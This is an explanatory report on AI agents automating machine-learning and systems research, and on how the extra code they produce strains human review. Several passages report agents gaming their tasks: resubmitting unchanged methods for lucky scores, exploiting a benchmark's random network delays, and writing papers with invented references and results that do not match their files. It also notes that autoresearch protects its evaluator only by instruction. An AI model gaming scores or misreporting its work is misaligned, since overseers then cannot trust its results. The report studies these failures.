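A language model can rewrite code, so it doesn't have to choose from a fixed list of options. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues presented in 2025, starts with a working program and an evaluator, a second program that runs and scores each version of the first. AlphaEvolve saves past versions with their scores. In each round, it puts a few of them into a prompt, Google's language model Gemini generates edits, the evaluator scores the edited program, and AlphaEvolve saves promising versions. Because it keeps several different approaches, it can return to one that looked worse at first.

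One task was to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs a basic operation on the chip. This one multiplied large tables of numbers during Gemini's own training. Engineers collected table sizes from real use, then used half in the search and kept the other half for testing. AlphaEvolve's version made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. By Amdahl's formula, those figures fit a kernel that takes up about 5 percent of training time. Google, which measured the gains itself, said such work now took days instead of weeks of expert effort, but people still chose the kernel and wrote the evaluator.

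### One GPU, five minutes a run

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, published *autoresearch* (2026), a version of this idea that fits on one GPU. Overnight, an AI agent improves the program that trains a small language model. A person writes the agent's instructions in plain language in *program.md*. The agent edits *train.py*, which contains the model's design, training procedure and hyperparameters. Neither of them changes *prepare.py*, which prepares the text and computes the score.

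The agent reads the code and the earlier results, makes a change and trains the model for exactly five minutes. The software measures the score in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen. A lower number means better predictions. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it; otherwise it goes back to the previous version. At about 12 runs an hour, the agent can complete about 100 overnight.

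Giving every run the same five minutes makes a large, slow model comparable with a small, fast one on the same machine. Protecting the evaluation is meant to prevent reward hacking, since an agent that could edit *prepare.py* could lower the score without improving the model. However, the protection is only an instruction, and Karpathy suggests switching off the coding tool's permission checks, so users who want an enforced barrier have to add it themselves.

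VentureBeat reported that the agent completed 126 runs in one overnight session and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, an improvement of 2.8 percent. Karpathy then left an agent to work on a 12-layer model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 worth keeping.

Twelve runs an hour for two days would make only 576. The two-day session used a private version of autoresearch, according to the notes to the *Leaderboard*, a list of records for nanochat, Karpathy's larger project for training small language models. The notes don't give the length of the runs or the number of GPUs. Garry's List says Karpathy ran a "bigger cousin" of the public software on eight GPUs. If the session used that system, it could have trained several models at once. Runs averaging four minutes would also account for the total, and the average could be that short because runs that crash end early.

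The leaderboard records how long eight GPUs take to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of 22 tests. Karpathy applied the changes to a 24-layer model, and the time fell 11 percent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. He had already tuned the project by hand and thought it was in good shape.

### Eighteen times the runs

Suppose a researcher does the same work by hand. Each training run takes five minutes, and she then needs 25 minutes to study the result and prepare the next change, so she completes 16 runs in an eight-hour day. An unattended loop with no time between runs completes 288 in 24 hours, 18 times as many. Removing the 25 minutes accounts for a factor of six, and running for 24 hours instead of eight accounts for a factor of three. Real agents take about a minute per run to plan and edit, which reduces the total to about 240.

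Running 18 times as many experiments does not produce 18 times the progress, partly because most runs yield no improvement. Karpathy's two-day session found about one useful change for every 35 attempts. Red Hat (2026), a software company that repeated the experiment on its own platform, kept 29 of 198 changes and improved the score by 2.3 percent. Red Hat may have kept a larger share partly because the loop keeps any change that scores better once, whereas Karpathy's 20 changes also worked on a larger model.

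Improvements also become rarer as the best result gets better. If runs were independent random tries, the expected number of new bests in n runs would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, which is 3.4 for 16 runs and only 6.2 for 288. A search that learns from its results should beat this, but it slows down too. SkyPilot, whose software manages computing jobs in the cloud, gave an agent 16 GPUs for eight hours. The agent submitted about 910 runs and lowered the score from 1.003 to 0.974, and about three quarters of that gain came in the first 200 runs. Part of the late gain may not be real, because the GPUs were of two types and the same code scored about 0.005 better on the faster type, which is more than the whole reported improvement after run 420.

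Many parallel runs are also redundant, because the agent can't use the result of one to plan another that starts at the same time. SkyPilot estimated that a single GPU would have needed 72 hours to reach the score that sixteen GPUs reached in eight. The sixteen GPUs were nine times as fast but used 128 GPU-hours instead of 72. But running in parallel also let the agent test six network widths in a single batch, and the best of them helped more than any single hyperparameter change. An agent that tried one width at a time might have given up after the first disappointing result.

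Some of the improvements are luck. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, and the keep-or-revert rule compares single runs. If none of the changes had any effect, the luckiest of 16 runs would score about 1.8 standard deviations better than average, and the luckiest of 288 about 2.9. Repeating a promising run exposes most of these flukes, but not a change that happens to suit the evaluation text, because every repeat uses the same text. One researcher asked Karpathy on GitHub whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" that text as a test.

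Karpathy's 20 changes passed a partial check of this kind, since the 22 GPT-2 tests differ from the text the agent had optimised for. Those tests are noisy, and when Karpathy trained the previous record-holder seven times, three models fell short of GPT-2. Averages are more reliable. Five models with the agent's changes averaged 0.269, compared with 0.257 for the seven without them, although those seven had trained for longer relative to their size.

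A change that helps a small model in a five-minute run may do nothing for a large one, or may harm it. Karpathy's 12-layer model trained well on batches of about half a million tokens of text, while a 26-layer model did better with a million. Short runs also favour whatever learns fastest at the start. In SkyPilot's test, deeper networks crashed or did worse because they completed too few training steps in five minutes. One learning-rate setting sometimes gave better results on the slower GPUs but always gave worse ones on the faster GPUs, where a run has time for about 9 percent more steps.

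### Agents against older search methods

Bayesian optimisation and related methods can also run hundreds of experiments overnight without a person or a language model, so the 18-fold gain over a researcher working by hand is not evidence that the agent is better than those methods. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) describes critics who said that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated tuning that large companies had used for years. Karpathy replied that the old architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet.

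*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested the two approaches on Karpathy's task. The researchers gave each of nine methods 24 hours of training time, split into five-minute runs, and repeated every search three times. Some methods could change only 14 hyperparameters, within ranges the researchers set, while others could rewrite the training code.

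TPE, published in 2011, divides past runs into good and bad ones and tries settings that are more typical of the good ones. CMA-ES, another of the older methods, samples settings from a probability distribution around the most promising region, then moves and reshapes the distribution based on the results. In a hybrid called Centaur, CMA-ES proposes settings for every run, but on about 30 percent of runs a language model receives the proposal and the state of the search and may substitute its own settings.

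| Method | What it could change | Best score, mean of three searches | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any training code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any training code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
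| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |

All the searches started from a score of about 0.991. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that agents do not beat classical search, even with the best models they tried. That is fair, but the agent using Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026, didn't clearly lose either. It trailed TPE by 0.0002, about a tenth of the spread between repeated searches, and three repeats are too few to separate methods that close. The smaller Qwen model did worse, and the classical methods reached a score similar to its code-writing agent's in about a quarter of the time. The comparison also favors the agents by leaving out the language models' response time.

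When the Qwen agent could only pick values for the 14 settings, it settled early on a narrow range and hardly improved on the starting score. Other methods that used a language model to choose settings kept proposing networks too large for the GPU's memory, which crashed 48 to 61 percent of their runs. That is roughly the rate for random search, although the model had access to every earlier crash. TPE, which keeps an explicit record of what worked, crashed in 11 percent of runs.

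Language models have information about the task that the older methods cannot learn from scores alone. In one of Centaur's runs, CMA-ES proposed a total batch of 133,143 tokens, and the language model changed this to 131,072, a power of two that suits the hardware. This information seems to help most when the language model controls only a small share of the runs. In the one search that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, the language model chose the settings in 32 percent of runs but produced only 25 percent of the improvements. When Qwen3.5-27B controlled 80 percent of the runs, Centaur did worse than CMA-ES alone.

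The test covers one small model, and its agents had no access to papers or the internet. Karpathy had claimed such access as one of his agents' advantages. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent can find ideas that nobody put into the search.

### Where the ideas came from

Karpathy acknowledged on Hacker News that his agent defaults to something like hyperparameter tuning without more specific instructions. For a second round, he told it to look for inspiration in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. The agent then wrote new parts for the network, some of which helped, and training time fell again, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours.

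The contest, known as the NanoGPT speedrun, has a public history of who contributed what. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, reviewed all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. Four of the records are credited jointly to agents and human contributors. METR rated none of the four as a deep idea, but recent human records looked much the same, so four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas. One of the agents was the first to notice that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months.

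By METR's classification, most of the speedup came from shallow and moderate improvements. Together they made training about 21 times faster, and the deeper ones added a further factor of about 1.5, for 31 times overall. But one of the deeper ones, a training algorithm called Muon, was later used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2. The contest records only successes, so we can't tell from it how many attempts by people or agents failed.

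Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger attempt. The company let two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, work for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps and allows changes only to the training algorithm and related settings. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 GPU-hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the human record of 2,990. They were good at tuning and at combining known methods, and they relied on methods that people kept publishing during the contest. When the company required every idea to be new, the agents did not improve on the baseline.

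They also didn't always adjust the learning rate when they tried a new algorithm, and Prime Intellect suspects that they abandoned some promising approaches as a result. They tended to add components and rarely tested whether the old ones still helped. A thorough round of removals on Claude's final version saved about 20 steps, a third of its lead over the human record. Prime Intellect calls its experiments a lower bound on what agents can do, and newer systems may do better. Smol AI reports that the company Recursive SI has since claimed top results on both the speedrun and Karpathy's task.

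### Karpathy's case for leaving the loop

Karpathy argues that researchers should stop prompting the next experiment themselves wherever an objective measure exists. "You have to remove yourself as the bottleneck," he says in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. He had tuned his training setup by hand for months, and an agent left alone overnight found adjustments he had missed, including some that interacted. He also thinks researchers at the large AI companies trust their intuition too much.

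The argument is strong for the 25 minutes between runs. A person adds little by approving each change to a learning rate when a five-minute run can test it and a bad result wastes only those five minutes. The argument is weaker for the work around the runs. Prime Intellect's staff stepped in about 100 times in two weeks, mostly to see what the agents were doing, but also to enforce the contest's rules, restart stalled work and stop an agent from spending too long on one method. In the first session, Claude repeatedly stopped as if it had finished, although it had been instructed to carry on, and spent about 22 hours idle while it waited for a person to give it directions.

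Karpathy extends the claim to any measure that is efficient to evaluate or has an efficient substitute, such as the score of a smaller model. Nobody can train a leading company's largest model 700 times, so he expects those companies to let many agents tune small models and then test the most promising changes at larger and larger sizes. He accepts that the work is much more complex at the scale of those companies but calls it "just engineering". He does not expect the gains to carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure, where he finds current models worse. In July 2026, METR (2026) cautioned that agents may solve textbook or toy problems well without being able to improve the leading developers' highly optimised algorithms.

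## Research agents on open-ended questions, 2024 to 2026

Karpathy's loop could keep or drop a change after five minutes because a lower number meant a better model. A researcher who asks how a language model's personality is structured has no such number to rely on. She has to choose what to measure, decide whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong or only the test was poor, and persuade others that the answer matters. To automate this kind of work, developers need another way to tell good research from bad, and many have adopted the one scientists use, which is to write up the work as a paper and have it reviewed.

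### From an idea to a reviewed paper

The AI Scientist, first presented in 2024 by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university colleagues, produces whole machine-learning papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the later version. A person names a subfield, and a language model proposes ideas, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan. It searches a database of papers and discards any idea too close to published work. It then writes code and runs experiments in four stages: a first working version, tuning of hyperparameters, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to show which matter. At each stage the system tries many versions of the code, and a model picks the most promising one as the starting point for the next stage. Finally, a model writes the paper from the notes and plots.

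An automated reviewer then reads the paper. OpenAI's o4-mini writes five separate reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading conference, and a final pass combines them into a decision to accept or reject. The team tested this reviewer on 1,000 human papers submitted to another conference, ICLR, which publishes its decisions. Its balanced accuracy was 69 percent, compared with 66 percent for people. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because a program that rejected every paper would have been right on about 65 percent of them, the same share as the automated reviewer.

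The averages are similar, but the automated reviewer erred toward accepting papers and people erred toward rejecting them. The automated reviewer accepted 83 percent of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 45 percent of those it had rejected, while people accepted 48 and 17 percent. Suppose a system writes 100 papers and five of them deserve acceptance. At these rates, the automated reviewer would accept four of the good papers and 43 of the bad ones, while people would accept two of the good ones and 16 of the bad.

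The human figures come from NeurIPS 2021, where two committees judged the same papers, so they measure how well one committee predicts another's decisions. The two conferences also had different submissions, and the automated reviewer's figure fell to 66 percent on papers from 2025, after o4-mini's training data ended. The comparison shows that the automated reviewer predicts a committee's decisions about as well as a second committee does, but not that it can recognise sound research. It is also weak evidence of how well the reviewer would judge machine-written papers, which may report experiments that never took place.

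The team also submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI, but not which. One paper scored above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed in advance. The workshop accepted about 70 percent of submissions, so about two of three typical papers would have been accepted. People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage. The team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. The published system uses OpenAI's o3 for ideas and Claude Sonnet 4 for code, so these results reflect models from 2025 or earlier.

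### Checking a paper against its files

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a reviewer misses by reading only the paper. For their project, ResearchArena, they gave three ordinary coding agents short guidelines and 13 computer science topics. Each agent wrote three papers per topic, 117 in total, at about $9 per paper.

An AI reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave papers by Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, an average score of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the average human submission to ICLR 2025. But this reviewer's average scores barely differed between human papers that ICLR accepted (5.59) and those it rejected (5.34), while human reviewers had given them 6.54 and 5.02.

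Zhang and colleagues then let AI reviewers inspect the code and logs, and two of the researchers examined every paper and its files themselves. Scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. Of the papers by Kimi Code, running K2.5, 77 percent reported results that did not match the files, and 72 percent contained invented references. The figures were 31 and 36 percent for Claude Code, and 5 and 8 percent for Codex, running GPT-5.4. Codex's papers mostly reported their results accurately but were thin, and many tested an idea on one small dataset and one model. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference.

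### Two unpublished questions

Conference reviewers have a few hours for each paper and may know little about its exact subject. In the NeurIPS experiment, a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. A developer can also submit many generated papers and report only the acceptances. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead used graders who had spent months on the same question. They took two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and gave an agent the central question from each. They then asked the original authors to grade the agent's paper like a conference submission, a method they call shadow evaluation. The agent could not look up the findings because they were not yet on the web.

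One question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data receives data unlike the kind it handles well. Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a model use tools and work for days. Each agent had $3,000 in model credits, additional GPU credits, web access, and five days, which the researchers later extended to six.

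The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and found and fixed faults in rented machines. The researchers repaired one bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline and asked for a more readable rewrite. Beforehand, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

Both papers failed. The original authors gave the persona paper a 2 and the table paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but problems began when the agents tested them.

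The agents tested their hypotheses on small datasets that were hand-picked or synthetic, and dropped a hypothesis when such a test failed. Because they started with their most ambitious idea, they ended up with the least interesting one. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The table agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

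Both agents also spent less than half of their credits, although they could check the balance at any time and had instructions to use it. One declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer rejected the paper again.

That reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the flaws that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also ran some further experiments, one of which overturned the persona paper's main claim, but neither agent tried a fundamentally different approach. The reviewer's verdicts don't show that an agent can recognize its own bad work, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts.

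Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. The graders were co-authors of the study and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which they disclose. The agents had to submit a paper and could not just report that they had failed. The original authors had worked for months and used far more GPU time, though this matters less because the agents did not use all the resources they had. Blind graders might have given somewhat higher scores, but scores of 1 and 2 are far below the level needed for acceptance.

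When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, they saw most of the same failures. This agent did find a real dataset that suited the problem, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. The findings cover Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol but not Anthropic's Fable 5, which the team could not test because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

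### Ten failures with benchmarks

Opus 4.8 did much better in another study, where every attempt received a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had it look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small models. They chose ten kinds of behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions). For each kind, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden from them.

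Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a survey of the literature and the results so far, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. A second model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it.

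The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the model scored 0.4 before training and 0.7 after it, the method closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when progress is uneven. For shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.40, and a single zero makes the score zero. The program also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

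The agents reduced all ten failures. For each failure, their best method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas. They had up to eight hours per idea and covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so includes some luck. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and people closed 20 percent. The human figure is the average for six researchers, and Anthropic adds that Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.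 Chen and colleagues also do not regard the human and agent results as directly comparable.

They also tested whether people could help by choosing the starting point. Thirty runs that each began with a human idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents in both groups had read the same survey of published work, so even those without a human idea had plenty of human research to draw on.

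The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance. Chen and colleagues did not report any of these 39 attempts as results.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65 percent of the gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the released model. These figures are weaker evidence than the hidden benchmarks because the agent had been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced them. The report was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but its later title drops "reliably" and covers only "well-characterized" failures.

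### Why the same model did well and badly

Opus 4.8 did the research in both studies, so a difference between models can't explain the results. The most likely explanation is that Chen and colleagues' agents had a measurable target, which spared them the decisions that went wrong in the shadow evaluations. They did not have to judge whether a test was strong enough to discard an idea, because the researchers had fixed the test. They lost half an hour on a failed idea and could use the leaderboard to choose the next approach. They also couldn't rescue a poor method with caveats, because caveats don't raise a benchmark score. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports a similar success on another scored problem, where agents outperformed people at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

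The studies also differed in their software and standards. Chen and colleagues' software began each round in a fresh session with a file of notes, which may have prevented the gradual loss of instructions that Kirgis and colleagues saw. The standards differed because a method can improve a benchmark without being original. For example, 98 percent of the agents' methods against sycophancy used one published technique, and such work might well have failed a conference review for lack of originality. Running an open question in Chen and colleagues' software would help to separate these explanations.

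People had done much of the work that made the problem measurable. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so using several different benchmarks was essential. There are no benchmarks for failures that nobody has noticed yet. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI safety research includes many tasks that are hard to check, where agents and people can overlook the same systematic error. Developers would then trust an unsafe model, even if no agent had cheated.

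### Letting the agent choose the question

People supplied the problem in both of those studies. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) set only a broad area, societal problems that an agent could study with open data. In each of five runs, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 15 to 17 candidate questions, discarded those that failed a list of checks, sent the best five to another model for criticism and chose one. It had 12 hours, not counting forced pauses, to choose the question, do the study on a laptop and write a first draft. All five runs produced a finished paper without research advice from a person. In one run, the model studied how to choose training examples so that a map made from satellite data would include small wetlands.

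The agent's choice was not completely free, however. Its instructions ran to about 7,300 words, with a further 2,400 on how to find a question, and Fujimura had revised them over 13 trial runs. When the instructions named computer science as the field, most of the studies the agents chose were about computer systems or tools for AI. After Fujimura replaced the field with a sentence about societal problems, 14 of 15 candidates were about such problems. Other parts of the instructions had also changed, but his choice of area evidently still mattered a great deal. Within that area, four of the five final studies used the same kind of satellite data.

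Only AI systems have evaluated the papers. Two models that read them without the data judged them to be at or near workshop level, did not clearly recommend any for a leading conference, and rated their novelty low. A third model, which could rerun the analyses, found a serious problem in one draft. The abstract presented the contribution of satellite data as a finding, although scrambled satellite data had produced changes just as large. The agent then corrected the claim. Fujimura reports that he departed from his registered plan by counting a pilot run after seeing three later results. The study shows that GPT-6.1 Sol can pick a question and finish the work. It is harder to say whether the questions were worth asking, because the manuscript reviewer in ResearchArena was poor at separating good papers from bad.

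### A protocol with a speed score

Some problems have a score for only part of the answer. A consensus protocol, for example, is a set of rules that lets several computers holding copies of the same data agree on the order of changes, even if some of the computers fail. Its speed is easy to measure, but tests can't establish that it is always correct because they cover only some of the possible failures and message orders.

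In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) first gave the task to Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol. It started from an existing protocol's code and, in 20 rounds, reduced the average delay from 196 to 180 milliseconds. The researchers then built software with notes on published protocols, reusable code and a framework for machine-checked proofs. Using this software, an agent designed a new protocol in about 24 hours, for roughly $200 of model use. Its average delay was 12 percent lower than the fastest existing protocol's when half the operations were writes, and 33 percent lower when nearly all were reads. The two attempts aren't a controlled comparison, since the first agent's code did not include two protocols that the new design builds on.

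Burgelin and colleagues needed human judgement throughout. Before the search, they corrected the notes an agent had drafted and decided which failures the protocol had to survive and what to optimise. During the search, they inspected the run so they could redirect it before it wasted more work. Afterwards, they found that the agent had exploited the benchmark. The simulated network gave every connection its own random delay, so the agent sent each request over two connections to benefit from the faster one. If the random part of the delay is spread evenly between 0 and 10 milliseconds, it averages 5 milliseconds for one connection but only 3.3 for the faster of two. The researchers removed the trick before the final measurements. They also had to check that the description of the protocol used in the proofs matched the code, because otherwise the proofs would not apply to it.

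### What people still did

Across the six studies, people set the resource limits every time, but the other steps varied.

| Study and research model | Question | Metric | Interpretation | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamada and colleagues: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 | People set the theme, system chose the question | System | System; people selected outputs | Workshop reviewers |
| Zhang and colleagues: Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, K2.5 | People set the topic, agent chose the question | Agent | Agent; people audited it | AI reviewers and people |
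| Kirgis and colleagues: Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | People | Agent | Agent | Original authors (Opus 4.8 papers) |
| Chen and colleagues: Opus 4.8 | People | People | People | Program, by score |
| Fujimura: GPT-6.1 Sol | Person set the area, agent chose the question | Agent, after AI criticism | Agent, after AI review | AI reviewers only |
| Burgelin and colleagues: GPT-6.1 Sol in the first trial | People | People | People | People |

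Researchers often say that agents lack research taste, the judgement of which questions and experiments are worth the effort. Proposing a sensible first idea seems to be the easier part of it. In the shadow evaluations, the original authors recognised the agents' opening hypotheses as similar to their own, and Chen and colleagues' agents did no better when they started from human ideas. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol had more trouble judging whether a test was good enough, whether a result mattered and when to start again. The evidence for GPT-6.1 Sol is thinner, but the AI reviewers also criticised Fujimura's papers more for their novelty and generality than for their correctness.

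How much this weakness holds back AI development depends on how much of that work can be scored. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who helped lead the shadow evaluations, argue in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that agents can make rapid progress on measurable goals, such as making existing systems more efficient, but that this won't lead to broad self-improvement. They acknowledge that broad self-improvement may not require open-ended research. If developers can make most of their progress by improving scores on known measures, they will need human taste mainly to choose the measures.

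## Output grows faster than people can review it, 2025 to 2026

Experts could grade the agents' work in the shadow evaluations because there were only two papers. Zhang and colleagues' agents wrote 117 papers, and two researchers had to examine every one. Companies that use coding agents have the same problem, since every change an agent writes adds to what colleagues have to read.

Developers submit such changes as pull requests, which are proposals to merge new code into the shared version. Another developer usually reads the code before it is merged and may ask for corrections. If no reviewer is free, the pull request has to wait.

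### Twenty-two reviews a day

Suppose one reviewer can handle m changes a day, and on average a changes arrive each day at random times. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to finished review, in days, is

W = 1/(m − a)

Suppose a hypothetical reviewer can review 22 changes a day. If 20 arrive each day, W is 1/2, so the average change takes half a working day, or four hours. About 22 minutes of that is review, and the rest is waiting. A queue forms even though the reviewer has spare time, because changes arrive in bunches and the reviewer can't use quiet periods to review changes that haven't arrived yet. If arrivals rise by 7.5 percent, to 21.5 a day, W becomes 1/0.5, so the average delay quadruples to two days.

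A 23 percent increase raises the number of changes arriving each day from 20 to 24.6. That is more than the reviewer can handle, so the formula no longer applies. The backlog grows by 2.6 changes a day, reaches 52 after four working weeks, and keeps growing without limit.

The formula assumes that some reviews take much longer than others. If they all took the same time, the wait would be about half as long, but it would still rise steeply near full capacity. Real teams can also react before the backlog becomes infinite by finding more reviewers, reading less carefully, or merging some changes that no one has read. In the invented case, raising capacity by 14 percent, to about 25 changes a day, would keep up with the 24.6 arriving, but the average change would take two days instead of half a day.

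### A company that doubled its pull requests

In early 2025 it wasn't clear that AI tools would give reviewers more to read. METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks from projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19 percent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they held back some tasks. In February 2026 METR reported that developers returning from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Because of the held-back tasks, this estimate probably understates the gain.

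Both trials timed the developers' own work, but a company also needs to know how much work that output creates for others. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year, and the company set no limit on their use of AI tools. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, average output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer per month, or 2.09 times as many.

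AI didn't necessarily cause all of the increase, because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. When He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same calendar month, they estimated a 1.46-fold gain associated with AI. They found little sign that developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so reviewers had more and longer changes to read.

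The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and wrote at least one review comment on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. AI reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19 percent.

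Although the share of pull requests with commented reviews fell, the number of such reviews rose. Since 21 percent of 3.1 is 0.65, the company produced about 1.7 times as many as before, only slightly more than the growth in the number of reviewers. Each reviewer's capacity for careful review seems to have stayed nearly constant, and the extra pull requests were handled in other ways. By the same arithmetic, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

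The delay before merging followed the same pattern. Among pull requests with a commented human review, the slowest tenth had taken more than about 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Across all pull requests, the delay fell again in 2026 because fewer of them went through careful review. The company met its target by removing human review from about a third of its changes. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, though this is a crude test of quality.

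### Seven hundred companies

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied records from more than 700 software companies, covering 2021 to March 2026. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, lines of code rose by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent after companies introduced coding agents. The number of completed tasks and product features showed no statistically significant change.

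TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose 49 percent, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Comments per pull request rose 35 percent. (TechRadar gives 49 percent for comments in one place and 35 in another, but UA.News also reports 35.) Reviewers asked for corrections nearly twice as often, and the share of employees who reviewed code grew 14 percent.

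The number of pull requests open at once equals the number arriving per day multiplied by the average number of days each stays open. With 23 percent more arriving and each staying open 49 percent longer, companies would have had about 83 percent more open at once, provided the flow was steady and nearly all were eventually merged.

Chen and Stratton conclude that code review has become the bottleneck. The evidence that review has slowed is strong, but the evidence that this explains the flat number of finished features is weaker. If every pull request takes three and a half days longer, the first ones arrive late, but after that the company merges as many per week as it submits. A delay reduces throughput only if the backlog keeps growing, developers abandon changes awaiting review, or they write less code because they spend more time reviewing. The press accounts don't show how much each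 of these happened. The lack of a statistically significant increase in finished features also doesn't rule out a small one.

The delay may have more than one cause. If reviewers send back more changes, developers spend more days correcting them, and hiring reviewers won't shorten that part of the delay. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that Chen and Stratton expect the bottleneck to shrink if AI writes better code. AI agents wrote 23 percent of review comments by March 2026. If the 35 percent rise in comments per pull request includes those comments, and agents wrote none before, people wrote only about 4 percent more comments per pull request.

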